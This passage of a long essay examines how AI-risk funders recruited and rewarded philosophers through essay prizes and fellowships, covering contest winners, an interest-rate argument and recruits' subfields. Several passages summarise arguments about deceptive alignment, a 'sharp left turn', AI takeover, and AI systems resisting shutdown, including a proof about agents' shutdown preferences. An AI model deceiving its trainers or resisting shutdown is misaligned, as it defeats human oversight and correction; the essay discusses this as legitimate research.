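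After the round closed, Longview Philanthropy's *Digital Sentience Fund* sought donors for about $2.5 million of vetted projects that still lacked funding. These included work by New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy on how companies should assess their models, a book tour for the philosopher Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience*, and placements at the Future Impact Group. Butlin and Mogensen have led projects there on the moral status of AI systems, and Derek Shiller, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, has been building a model there to estimate the probability that an AI system is conscious.

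A second round closed on 24 July 2026. *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* describes somewhat more specific technical directions than the previous year's, and Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* mentions interpretability, experiments and measuring welfare. Longview also offered stipends to people who wanted to spend a few months to a year moving into the field, including students who needed money for a degree. It shares information about its grantees on request but doesn't publish a list, so it's unclear how many are philosophers.

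## Essay prizes on AI risk

In 2022 and 2023, two funders offered large prizes to almost anyone who could change their minds about AI. Carlsmith's reviewers, by contrast, criticised a single report, and Open Philanthropy chose most of those reviewers.

### The Future Fund's offer

The Future Fund was the grantmaking arm of a foundation funded by the profits of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Beckstead, the philosopher who had investigated GPI's first grant for Open Philanthropy, was working there by 2022. That September, he offered awards of $15,000 to $1.5 million in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*. He thought outsiders had hardly examined the judgement calls behind the fund's interest in AI, and he considered it quite possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow".

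For the largest prizes, the fund published its probability for each of three claims and promised set amounts to anyone whose essay persuaded it to change one of those probabilities by enough.

| Claim | Fund's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
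| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | not offered |

The probabilities were Beckstead's own estimates. Entrants might reasonably doubt that people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit a mistake, so he added a panel of superforecasters who could recommend a prize of $200,000 or more if the fund wrongly refused one of the big awards.

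Paying authors to change the funder's estimate gives them a reason to disagree with the funder. Someone who showed that 15% was about right could win at most $200,000, for writing the new standard reference on the question, while someone who persuaded the fund to lower its estimate to 7% could win $500,000. Beckstead admitted this and thought it hard to avoid, since only a changed belief would change the fund's decisions.

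Beckstead said he liked valid arguments with carefully examined premises, which he called "analytic philosopher style", and gave Carlsmith's report as his example. This preference seemed to favor philosophers, but he also said that the reviews of that report, several of them by philosophers, would not have won large prizes. The reviewers had questioned many of its premises but had not changed his estimate much.

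FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, before the deadline. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. He had also intended the competition to test whether big prizes can buy useful knowledge, but that test never took place. He advised people with half-finished entries to send them to Open Philanthropy, which was planning a smaller contest.

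### Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest

Open Philanthropy (2023) asked entrants to address one of two questions: how likely is it that AGI is developed by January 2043, and, if it is developed by 2070, how likely is an existential catastrophe because people lose control of it? The judges were staff, and the organisers kept their names secret so that nobody could write for a particular reader. The judges' own answers ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second.

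Under Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* (2023), one or two judges read every essay without the author's name and removed any that were not serious, including those that showed no engagement with the academic literature. Up to four judges then chose at least 24 finalists, and up to eight picked the winners. They scored each essay from 0 to 10 on whether it changed a judge's beliefs (weighted 67%) and whether it clarified the underlying concepts (33%).

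An essay could win by changing a judge's central estimate or the shape of their uncertainty, or by showing which further research would be worth doing.

The 135 entries competed for $225,000. Schukraft, who organised the contest and has a doctorate in philosophy, announced six winning essays by eight people.

| Author | Prize | Field | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | $50,000 | Economics | Financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years |
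| Quintin Pope | $50,000 | Computer science | Human evolution is no evidence that AI abilities will suddenly outrun alignment |
| David Wheaton | $37,500 | Not confirmed | Deceptive alignment is less than 1% likely by default |
| Zach Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Economics | Comparable past events give a starting estimate of the risk of AI takeover |
| Michael Cohen | $25,000 | AI research | Systems trained to imitate people are probably safe |
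| Alex Bates | $25,000 | Not confirmed | Single-number estimates hide how uncertain the risk is |

None of the eight is known as an academic philosopher. The CAIS fellows Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini entered their essay on language agents but did not win.

Several of the winning arguments were nevertheless of a kind that philosophers make. Pope, for example, attacked an analogy between human evolution and AI training. Some people use it to predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas while its good behaviour doesn't. They point out that human abilities exploded within a few thousand years, and that people then stopped pursuing the reproduction for which evolution had selected them. Pope replied that the explosion came from culture, which let people keep knowledge that had mostly been lost when each generation died. Developers already keep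 what an AI system learns in training, so a system has no similar store of lost learning to unlock. This rebuts the analogy fairly well, though a sudden jump could still have some other cause.

To deceive its trainers, a system needs long-term goals of its own and an understanding that it is in training. Wheaton argued that a model trained on human writing would grasp what its trainers wanted before it had either, so training would point it towards the intended goal. That may be the usual order, but a figure below 1% requires a lot of confidence in it.

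Bates worked on the same kind of calculation as Carlsmith's. Suppose a catastrophe requires two things to go wrong, and each has either a 10% or a 90% chance of doing so. Using the average of 50% for each gives a risk of 25%. This is also the average across the four equally likely combinations, which have risks of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, but in three of the four the risk is below 10%. A funder that only maximises expected value can still use 25%. The spread matters if the funder can find out which case it is in, or if different cases call for different spending.

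#### What the judges learned

In the same announcement, Schukraft awarded a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which forecasters and experts had debated existential risks. The staff considered the tournament's results, which came from outside the contest, "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". Open Philanthropy had already recommended $6.3 million for the institute.

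Several readers took the list of winners as a sign that Open Philanthropy was becoming less worried about AI. The organiser told them that the winning entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". He added that a contest for the best challenges to the funder's views would naturally produce winning essays more sceptical of AI risk than the funder was.

This only partly explains the result. None of the judges put the probability of catastrophe above about 50%, so an essay arguing that disaster was nearly certain would have challenged them too, and no such essay won. Perhaps the pessimists wrote worse essays, or the judges had already heard their arguments. Schukraft said the judges found some of the winners' arguments much more convincing than others but didn't say which, so outsiders can't tell what Open Philanthropy learned from the $225,000 contest.

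### The argument from interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published their essay in January 2023, two months before the contest opened. They reasoned that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term interest rates would already be high, whether investors expected it to go well or badly.

People who expect to be much richer in a few years have little reason to save now, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save either. In both cases they lend less and borrow more, which pushes up the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. Economists summarise this as

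$$r = \rho + \sigma g.$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate and $g$ is the economic growth rate. $\rho$ measures how much people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it, and $\sigma$ measures how much they want to keep their spending steady over time. With $\rho$ at 1% and $\sigma$ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%. If everyone knew that AI would raise growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%.

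Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will die out next year, and who otherwise expects the same income as now, could borrow $10 at zero interest and expect to repay only $5 on average. Borrowing would stay attractive to them until the interest rate reached 100%.

Investors are uncertain about when transformative AI will arrive and how it will turn out, so Chow and his co-authors assigned probabilities to both in their model. They took their dates from Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, whose 2022 estimates imply about a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043. They used the Future Fund's 15% probability that it would end in extinction, and assumed 30% growth otherwise. The model predicted a 30-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI were impossible. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%.

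The model predicts too high a rate even without AI, so the difference of about three percentage points is more informative than the 5.9%. The predicted rate depends heavily on the date but very little on whether AI goes well. Raising the chance of extinction from 0% to 100% increases it only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

| Investors' belief about transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
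| 10% chance by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% chance by 2043 | 3 points |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13 points |

Real rates had never exceeded 5% in the data that Chow and colleagues examined, so investors clearly weren't expecting AI to transform the world within a few years. The data are much weaker evidence about whether investors held more modest expectations of AI. The 30-year rate rose by two points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attributed mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks. If AI had moved rates by half a point, the effect would be undetectable among changes of that size. The contest judges' estimates of the chance of AGI by 2043 ranged from 10% to 45%, so the argument mainly challenged the judges at the top of that range.

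The evidence from interest rates also shows only what investors believe. To draw a conclusion about AI itself, Chow and colleagues relied on the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect all public information because anyone who knew better could make money by trading. They estimated that if long-term rates should be three percentage points higher, investors could make about $1 trillion by betting against US government bonds. It would be odd for all investors to pass up that much money.

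#### Can anyone profit from being right?

The main objection is that the winnings from a bet on early AI might be worthless to the investor. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such a bet ties up capital until the investor is either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. A clever investor who expects transformative AI soon would spend more now, but one person's extra spending is far too small to correct interest rates.

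A reader commenting on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the essay, made a related point. Investment firms pay analysts to find out whether a company's shares are too cheap, the reader argued, but nobody pays them to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that clients can decide how much to save.

Chow and his co-authors had partly anticipated this. They argued that the bet pays off if other investors reach the same view a few years before AI arrives, since bond prices would fall then and the investor would have time to enjoy the money. It fails only if other investors never realize what is coming. This is a good reply for someone who expects a gradual transition with plenty of warning, but it doesn't help much if the transition is sudden. Even in the gradual case, the investor first has to survive years of possible losses. Low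 interest rates are therefore good evidence that most wealthy savers in 2023 didn't expect transformative AI soon, but rather weak evidence that they were right.

### The shutdown contest

Philosophers did better in a contest aimed mainly at people who had never done alignment research. In late 2022 AI Alignment Awards invited short proposals on two problems, goal misgeneralisation and how to build AI systems that accept being shut down. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* advertised prizes of up to $100,000, with most expected to be between $1,000 and $20,000. Open Philanthropy recommended $75,000 for the shutdown contest.

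The AI Alignment Awards contest received 118 submissions and awarded seven final prizes totalling $61,000, according to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*. Thornley won the largest, $16,000, for his theorems on shutdown and his proposal to use incomplete preferences. The organisers announced the prizes in July 2023, while he was still a fellow at the Center for AI Safety. Open Philanthropy therefore supported much the same work with both a fellowship and a prize.

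Paul de Font-Reaulx, a philosophy doctoral student at the University of Michigan, won $5,000 for a paper on predicting human preferences. An AI system can't learn people's preferences about every possible outcome one at a time, so it has to predict most of them. De Font-Reaulx argued that this is more feasible than it seems, because people regularly do it. They can guess what a friend would want in a situation neither has considered, because they know that the friend wants some things for the sake of other things. A machine that learned how a person's preferences depend on one another might be able to do the same. John Wentworth, one of the judges, found the idea new and interesting but thought the paper did little to develop it technically.

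Another winner, Maximilian Snyder, received $11,000 for a short impossibility proof. Snyder considered two conditions that a designer would probably want:

- If two options carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected value.
- If one option is better than another both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers it, whatever the chances of shutdown. (An agent like this won't pay to change those chances.)

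The following numbers show how the two conditions conflict.

| Option | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |

The agent prefers A to B because the chance of shutdown is the same and A has the higher expected value. It prefers B to C because B is better whether or not shutdown happens. It prefers C to D for the same reason it prefers A to B. But D is better than A whether or not shutdown happens, so the agent also prefers D to A, which makes its preferences circular. Anyone who wants an agent with sensible preferences has to give up one of the conditions. Nate Soares, who judged the entry, expected the result to be useful for sorting proposals by which condition they drop.

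In comments on the contest's announcement, several machine learning researchers complained that the panel included no senior member of their field, and one doubted that anybody could use a 500-word essay to make progress on corrigibility, the problem of building AI that accepts correction. The organisers replied that they weren't mainly trying to attract established researchers. Thornley got round the word limit by attaching a full paper.

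### Automating philosophy

In 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran a competition on whether machines could do philosophy. In *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, Cotton-Barratt defined philosophy as trying to find, by thinking, answers that nobody can observe, and wisdom as thinking that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. He worried that AI might become clever faster than it became wise. For example, a superintelligent system could wipe out humanity to secure its own power and, on reflection, regret it.

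The competition drew 90 entries for a $25,000 pool, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*. The judges had planned a first prize of $10,000, but after reading the essays they cut it to $7,000 and spread the money more evenly. Two of the four judges were philosophers, Brad Saad of GPI and David Manley of the University of Michigan.

None of the four top prizes, worth $20,000 in total, went to someone known as an academic philosopher. At least four philosophers were among the ten runners-up and received $500 each. Richard Yetter Chappell proposed using AI to map the whole philosophical literature so that anyone could see which objections were unanswered. Maximilian Noichl built a small working version of such a map for the philosophy of AI. Jacob Sparks asked what a machine would need in order to make moral judgements, and Jimmy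 Alfonso Licon argued that philosophers who really care about the truth should help build their own replacements. Linh Chi Nguyen, another judge, liked Chappell's and Licon's entries but thought Chappell's wasn't very relevant to making AGI go well and Licon's would tell people who followed the competition nothing new.

Unlike Open Philanthropy, AI Impacts published the judges' criticisms of the winners, some of them severe. Rudolf Laine won first prize for essays arguing that much of wisdom comes from "amortised optimisation", or reusing the results of past effort instead of solving each problem from scratch. Manley objected that following an inherited practice is wise only if one has good reason to trust it, since people also inherit superstitions. He was also uneasy about building machines whose advice people would trust without being able to see the reasoning behind it.

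Saad's comments on the second-placed essay, by Thane Ruthenis, reveal the most about the distance between academic philosophy and the online AI safety community. Saad recognised many of the essay's interesting ideas from earlier writing in that community, and suspected that he would have greatly overestimated its originality if, like many academic philosophers, he had not known that work. He also thought that Ruthenis theorised about philosophy without showing much familiarity with the discipline. Both points suggest that the two groups could save each other some work.

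### Smaller prizes for longtermism

The prize money was much smaller by 2025. The staff of the Effective Altruism Forum and the editors of *Essays on Longtermism*, which Thorstad helped to edit, invited responses to the book's chapters and themes (EA Forum, *Essays on Longtermism Competition*). The competition drew 67 entries and awarded three prizes worth $2,000 in total (Tremlett 2025, *‘Essays on Longtermism’ Competition Winners*). Aaron Bergman won $1,000 for arguing that utilitarians should accept that no amount of happiness can make up for some kinds of suffering. David Goodman and an author writing as Arepo won $500 each, for essays on preserving information and on "fruit-picking as an existential risk". None of the three is known as an academic philosopher, and none of their essays' titles mentions AI.

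A more recent competition covered effective altruist funding, field-building in San Francisco, and forecasting that could inform decisions. In *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, the organisers single out an essay about the fortunes that the founders of the AI company Anthropic have promised to give away.

### Who can afford to write for a prize

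Open Philanthropy's contest paid an average of $1,667 per entry, and about 4% of entrants won a prize. A CAIS fellow received $60,000 without having to finish a paper first. A philosopher who needs six months to learn about AI can't rely on a 4% chance of a prize to fund them, so contests mostly attract people who already have an argument or can produce one in their spare time. Halperin and his co-authors, for example, applied a standard equation from their own field to a new question, whereas Gallow and Goldstein spent months in San Francisco learning a literature that was new to them.

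Open Philanthropy's scoring also favoured essays that changed a judge's beliefs about a probability, which counted for two thirds of the marks. Gallow's paper on instrumental convergence contains no estimate of how likely dangerous AI is, so a reader could accept all of it without changing their own estimate. Open Philanthropy also warned that its judges would find essays of more than 5,000 words harder to engage with, and many philosophy articles are about twice that length.

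A prize can reach people whom no fellowship committee would have picked. Open Philanthropy's contest required no degree, job or references, and the first judges didn't see entrants' names. Wheaton won $37,500 for one essay. AI Alignment Awards had more trouble finding the newcomers it hoped for. One of its prizes went to a team that included Ethan Perez, an established AI researcher who was advising the contest, though he took no share of the money. Ruthenis won prizes from both AI Alignment Awards and AI Impacts, totalling $17,000. Chris Leong, who came third at AI Impacts, had already spent years organising AI safety programs in Australia. According to ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* (2025), he then led a research project on wise AI advisers and took up a fellowship to continue it.

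## Which departments and subfields the programs drew on

Most of the essay prizes went to people outside academic philosophy. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 program gave posts and awards to philosophers, most of whom worked on ethics, decision theory or the philosophy of mind. Nearly all of these philosophers belonged to the analytic tradition.

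### The recruits

The table below covers 29 people. Fourteen held research or leadership posts in philosophy at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), according to its staff lists from June 2022 and two later dates. Twelve were CAIS fellows and four were AI2050 early-career fellows. Thornley is counted in both the GPI and CAIS groups. The table omits students, affiliates and anyone who left GPI before June 2022.

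Each person is listed with one main subject, based on their work before recruitment where a biography or paper documents it. A † marks a subject based on work during or after recruitment, which may reflect the job more than the person's background. A dash marks an unconfirmed entry.

| Philosopher | Doctorate | Post when recruited | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPI* | | | |
| Greaves | — | Oxford philosopher | Population ethics† |
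| MacAskill | — | Oxford philosopher | Ethics† |
| Mogensen | — | Tutorial fellow, Jesus College, Oxford | Meta-ethics and moral epistemology |
| Thornley (also CAIS) | Oxford | Doctoral student, Oxford | Population ethics |
| Thorstad | Harvard | New PhD | Bounded rationality |
| Francis | — | — | Population ethics† |
| Bales, Tarsney, Thomas, Wilkinson | — | — | Decision theory† |
| Butlin, Saad | — | — | Philosophy of mind† |
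| Barrett | — | — | Political philosophy† |
| Timothy Williamson (not the well-known Oxford professor) | — | — | — |
| *CAIS* | | | |
| Barrington | Michigan | Doctoral student | Ethics† |
| D'Alessandro | — | Postdoc, Munich | Ethics† |
| Gallow | — | Senior research fellow, Dianoia Institute | Causation, chance and choice |
| Goldstein | — | Associate professor, Dianoia Institute | Logic |
| Harding | Stanford | Doctoral student | Philosophy of cognitive science† |
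| Hong | Southern California | New PhD | Ethics† |
| Kirk-Giannini | — | Assistant professor, Rutgers–Newark | Philosophy of mind† |
| Laskowski | — | Assistant professor, Maryland | Honesty and belief† |
| Lloyd | Yale | Doctoral student | Ethics of time |
| Long | New York University | New PhD | Philosophy of mind |
| Sharadin | — | Assistant professor, Hong Kong | Ethics of AI† |
| *AI2050* | | | |
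| Eggert | Oxford | Early-career fellow, Oxford | Non-consequentialist ethics |
| Kasirzadeh | — | — | Ethics and governance of AI† |
| Vold | — | Assistant professor, Toronto | Philosophy of cognitive science and AI |
| Fazelpour | — | Northeastern University | — |

Twelve of the 29 work mainly on ethics and one on political philosophy. Seven work mainly on decision theory, rational choice or logic, and another seven on mind, language or cognition. The other two have no confirmed subject.

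These numbers are small enough for a few judgement calls to matter. Seven of the 27 people with a subject (26%) are in decision theory, rational choice and logic, but moving two people out of or into that group would make the figure 19% or 33%. Only nine people have a subject taken from earlier work. Four of them worked on ethics, three on rational choice or logic, and two on the mind, so the overall pattern doesn't depend entirely on what the programs asked people to do.

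The doctoral column is less informative, with eight confirmed entries from seven well-known research universities in the United States or England. Those eight aren't a random sample, because CAIS's students and recent graduates are much easier to trace to a department than its professors.

The AI2050 group may also be incomplete. The program's first early-career cohort had 15 members, including Karina Vold (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *Karina Vold recognized with AI2050 Early Career Fellowship*) and Sina Fazelpour (Northeastern University, *Dr Sina Fazelpour selected as an AI2050 Early Career Fellow*). Each fellow could receive up to $300,000 over two years from Schmidt Futures, the Schmidts' philanthropic organisation, which ran the program at the time. Some of the 25 fellows named later in Schmidt Sciences (2024) and the 28 named in Schmidt Sciences (2025) may be philosophers too.

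### People and departments in common

Thornley had ties to the most programs. His Oxford doctorate was about the moral importance of preventing global catastrophes and protecting future generations. According to FIG, after his time in San Francisco he was a GPI postdoc and a CAIS research affiliate at the same time.

Other recruits wrote together. The publication list in the Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* includes a survey of arguments for catastrophic AI risk by Bales of GPI and two CAIS fellows, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini. Butlin of GPI worked with Long and Harding on the 2024 report about AI welfare. The list also includes a 2021 working paper on time discounting by an author named Lloyd, probably the Yale student whom CAIS chose a year later, and a paper by Lara Buchak, who gave a guest lecture to the CAIS fellows.

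At least five of the 29 were at Oxford when one of these programs recruited them. This is unsurprising for GPI's recruits, since GPI is an Oxford institute. Eggert was also at Oxford, but a different funder gave her an award for work on a different subject.

Two of the twelve CAIS fellows came from the Australian Catholic University's Dianoia Institute. One came from the University of Hong Kong, which had already hired a second fellow and hired a third, Goldstein, soon afterwards. These are high numbers for two departments far from San Francisco. They might reflect the programs' preferences, but colleagues also tell one another about opportunities, and a small group of friends can easily account for two or three of twelve places.

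### How the recruits compare with the profession

The PhilPapers Survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in October and November 2020, is the best available picture of the profession. They invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them faculty members in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed the survey.

About 80% of the respondents placed themselves in the analytic tradition. Only 6% chose continental philosophy, a family of mostly European approaches that draws on figures such as Hegel, Heidegger and Foucault. None of the 27 recruits with a confirmed subject works mainly in that tradition. This is weak evidence of bias, because a random choice of 27 people from a profession that was 6% continental would have about a 19% chance of including no continental philosophers.

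The survey probably understates how common continental philosophers are. Specialists in particular traditions, including continental, African and Asian philosophy, were only about half as common among the respondents as in the population that Bourget and Chalmers invited. If the true continental share were 12%, the chance of picking none would fall to about 3%, which would be hard to attribute to luck. But the 12% figure assumes that people who call themselves continental were underrepresented to the same degree.

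The most common specialisms in the survey were epistemology (the study of knowledge and belief), metaphysics, normative ethics and philosophy of mind, so the programs' many ethicists and philosophers of mind are roughly what one would expect. Decision theory is much more common in these programs than in the profession. It isn't among the first twenty specialisms in the results of the survey's first round in 2009, which PhilPapers appears to list by size, with philosophy of mind first and continental philosophy sixteenth. It is most prominent at GPI, where four of the 13 philosophers with a confirmed subject work mainly on it, while none of the AI2050 philosophers do.

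#### Consequentialists and virtue ethicists

In the 2020 survey, 31% of respondents accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, 32% deontology and 37% virtue ethics, which starts from what a person of good character would do. Some chose more than one, and 21% chose only consequentialism. A random group of 29 philosophers would therefore include roughly six to nine consequentialists.

Nobody has surveyed the recruits, so the share who were consequentialists is unknown. GPI's mission was to help people do the most good "in impartial terms", which is close to how consequentialists understand morality. But Eggert works mostly on non-consequentialist ethics, and Barrington defended absolute constraints. Many people also study expected value without thinking that it determines what is right.

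The near-absence of virtue ethics is easier to see. It was the most popular of the three theories in the survey, yet "virtue" appears in none of the 101 philosophy titles on GPI's publication list or in the titles of the CAIS papers. A virtue ethicist might have asked, for example, whether a machine could be honest in the way a good person is honest, which is a different question from whether it follows a rule against lying or whether its lies have bad results.

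### What is thin or missing

The programs drew only a little on political philosophy. GPI's publication list has six philosophical papers under that heading, compared with 67 on future generations and decision theory. The six include work by Barrett on social experiments in an unjust world and a paper by MacAskill and a co-author on how to make political institutions take the long term into account. Eggert and Kasirzadeh add some work on rights and governance. This is surprisingly little, given that AI risk research covers AI-run dictatorships and competition between companies.

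No recruit has feminist philosophy or the philosophy of race as a confirmed main subject, and none of the titles on GPI's philosophy list mentions gender or race. The same is true of critical theory, which examines how institutions and ideas keep some people in power over others. No recruit specializes in Chinese, Indian, African or any other non-Western philosophy either. The survey is little help in judging how unusual that is, because it included no questions drawn from non-Western traditions.

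Science and technology studies examines how technologies develop within particular laboratories, companies and governments. Vold comes closest to the field, since her post was at Toronto's Institute for the History and Philosophy of Science and Technology, but her research is on the mind and cognitive science.

Historians of philosophy are missing too, although the survey's respondents most often identified with Aristotle, Hume and Kant. The closest match on GPI's list is an outside author's paper on human extinction from the perspective of Thomas Aquinas's followers. A subject's absence isn't necessarily a fault, since few people would expect an AI program to hire a specialist in medieval thought. Omitting political philosophy and science and technology studies is harder to defend, because both deal with how people control powerful institutions and machines.

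### Why these philosophers?

There are no public figures on applicants' specialisms, so the pattern cannot be explained by comparing the people the programs accepted with those they rejected. The explanations below rely on indirect evidence instead.

#### Eligibility rules and advertised questions

If the advertisements did the sorting, the recruits should match their wording and change when the wording changes.

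GPI's first philosophy posts were open to people with a PhD on any philosophical topic, but applicants had to show "genuine interest" in effective altruism and in research related to GPI's agenda, according to *New releases*, an early announcement of the vacancies. GPI later preferred certain subfields, but that preference was gone by 2023, when PhilJobs listed a senior post with the specialism "Open".

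The kind of philosopher recruited changed at about the same time. None of the ten philosophers on the June 2022 staff list had philosophy of mind as a main subject. Four more philosophers appear as research staff on later lists, and two of them, Butlin and Saad, work on consciousness. This is consistent with the advertisement's wording having had an effect, but GPI was also taking up digital minds as a topic, which may have mattered more.

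The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) invited philosophers "from a variety of backgrounds" to apply for its fellowship. In the comments on *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*, the organisers were willing to consider even an undergraduate with significant research experience. Nothing in those rules excluded feminist or continental philosophers, but the suggested questions may not have appealed to them.

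#### Networks around effective altruism

If personal connections mattered most, many recruits would have had links to effective altruist organisations before they were chosen, and they would come from the same few places.

GPI recruited through this network. In December 2017, Wiblin, Hutchinson and Harris (2017) promoted its first three vacancies in a podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers service in the effective altruism movement. Hutchinson was setting up the institute at the time. The introduction compared the plan to the rise of neoliberalism, which had moved from the fringe of economics to the mainstream partly because its leaders trained academics to develop their ideas. The comparison suggests that GPI wanted to build a school of thought as well as hire good philosophers. Habiba Islam, an 80,000 Hours adviser, later sat on GPI's board of advisers.

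Of the twelve CAIS fellows, Thornley and Long had worked at Oxford institutes linked to effective altruism, and Lloyd had probably written for one. The other nine have no confirmed earlier post at such an institute, though D'Alessandro received an Open Philanthropy course grant at some point. CAIS had also advertised on a general philosophy jobs site two weeks before it posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Connections probably helped some people hear about the fellowship or want to apply, but they don't account for most of the fellows.

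AI2050 is a rough comparison because its money came from elsewhere. None of its philosophers is known for decision theory or population ethics, as the network explanation would predict. But its research questions were also different, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the network from that of the questions.

#### Formal methods and the problems posed

The programs may have recruited decision theorists because they needed decision theory. If so, specialists in formal methods should have worked on formal problems, and programs whose problems were less formal should have recruited fewer such specialists.

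Gallow fits this pattern well because he already worked on chance and choice and used both to examine instrumental convergence. Goldstein is a poor fit, since he trained in logic but wrote about wellbeing and language agents. Thornley produced the most formal results of any fellow, but came from population ethics. Population ethics uses many axioms and impossibility proofs, so his change of subject may have been smaller than it seems.

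In 2025 the Future Impact Group, where Thornley led projects, asked for "decision and game theory specialists" and people with machine learning experience. It also wanted "well-read generalists", so it didn't consider formal training essential for everyone.

A need for decision theorists would explain why the programs hired some, but it does much less to explain why they hired almost no political philosophers to work on questions about governments and companies.

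#### Who applied

The programs may have chosen fairly from applicants who were already mostly analytic ethicists and decision theorists. If so, the applicants and recruits would have similar backgrounds, and wider advertising would make little difference unless it persuaded philosophers from other subfields to apply.

There is a little evidence on advertising. The Global Priorities Institute sent its vacancies to a mailing list for intercultural philosophy, where it particularly encouraged women and black and ethnic minority candidates to apply. The Global Priorities Institute posted there again when it was recruiting for 2023. No specialist in a non-Western tradition appears on its later staff lists. Such philosophers evidently had a chance to hear about the jobs, so either few of them applied or GPI preferred other candidates. (The staff lists don't record ethnicity, so they can't show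 whether the encouragement had any effect on that.)

The Global Priorities Institute had no general shortage of interested philosophers. In an update on its 2019 visitor program, it reported that it had filled every place for philosophers but still had places for economists. It could therefore have looked for a wider mix of philosophers, at least among visitors.

Even a full list of applicants might not show whether selection was biased. Suppose ten feminist philosophers applied to a program that accepted one applicant in ten. If every applicant had the same chance, the program would still have a 35% chance of choosing none of the ten. Distinguishing bad luck from bias would require figures from several programs or years.

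#### What the evidence can separate

The formal eligibility rules can largely be set aside for CAIS, and there is direct evidence of network ties for only a minority of recruits. The other two explanations are almost impossible to separate, because a philosopher who reads a list of questions about preferences and probabilities will decide whether to apply partly by judging whether they have the right skills. Philosophers who were a poor fit would then not apply, and the program would not have to reject them.

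### Did the problems have to be formal?

The selection is defensible because some of the problems need formal training. For example, only someone who could read the supposed coherence theorems closely was likely to notice that they didn't prove what people claimed. The formal work on shutdown also led to a training method that researchers have tried on real models, which is rare for a philosophical idea. A seven-month fellowship leaves little time to learn decision theory from scratch, so it makes sense to pick people who already know it or something close to it.

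Formal methods also have wide support in the profession. In the 2020 survey, 56% of respondents counted formal philosophy among the most useful or important methods, and 71% counted conceptual analysis. Favouring both, as a program might, was therefore fairly ordinary among philosophers, even if few of them specialise in decision theory.

The critic replies that someone chose to pose the problems this way. A decision theorist studying the off switch, for example, asks which preferences would lead an agent to let people press it. A political philosopher might ask who should be allowed to press it and who could overrule them. A researcher in science and technology studies might watch how engineers behave when pressing it would lose their company a contract. A feminist philosopher who has studied why institutions ignore women's complaints might ask whose warnings people would take seriously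 enough to press it. All of these factors affect whether a dangerous system gets switched off, but only the first looks like a problem for decision theory.

The critic can also point out that such choices tend to reinforce themselves. GPI invited its fellows to help set the research agenda, so the people it hired to work on one set of questions could help write the next, and would naturally include questions they knew how to answer.

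CAIS argued for involving philosophers because they are skilled with imprecise concepts. That argument fits poorly with the defence of favouring formal training, since political philosophers, historians and many continental philosophers have this skill as well as decision theorists. If imprecise concepts were the difficulty, formal training was only one of several qualifications for dealing with them.

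The defence seems right about why the programs wanted decision theorists, and the critics seem right about why the programs should have wanted other people too. There is no sign that anyone meant to exclude a subfield. GPI broadened its hiring, and the Future Impact Group looked for generalists. But a program that frames its research in terms of an agent and its preferences will keep finding work for people who study those topics, and its organizers may take a long time to notice which questions they haven't asked.

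The advertised range has since widened. In the call for its 2026 fellowship, the Center for AI Safety named only one branch of philosophy, political philosophy.

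## Whether the funding shaped what philosophers concluded

A funder can influence philosophers without telling anyone what to write. It can pay for research on some questions but not others. It can make some answers riskier to give, for instance if a philosopher expects to lose their next grant over a sceptical paper. It can also affect who is still working on the subject ten years later by renewing some people's contracts and letting others lapse.

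Funding could greatly change the balance of opinion among researchers by affecting whose careers continue, even if nobody changed their mind. A field might start with 100 researchers, evenly split on whether AI is very dangerous. If a funder renewed the contracts of 60% of the worried researchers but only 40% of the sceptics in each of three rounds, about 11 worried researchers and three sceptics would remain. A newcomer who asked them would find more than three quarters worried.

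### The critics

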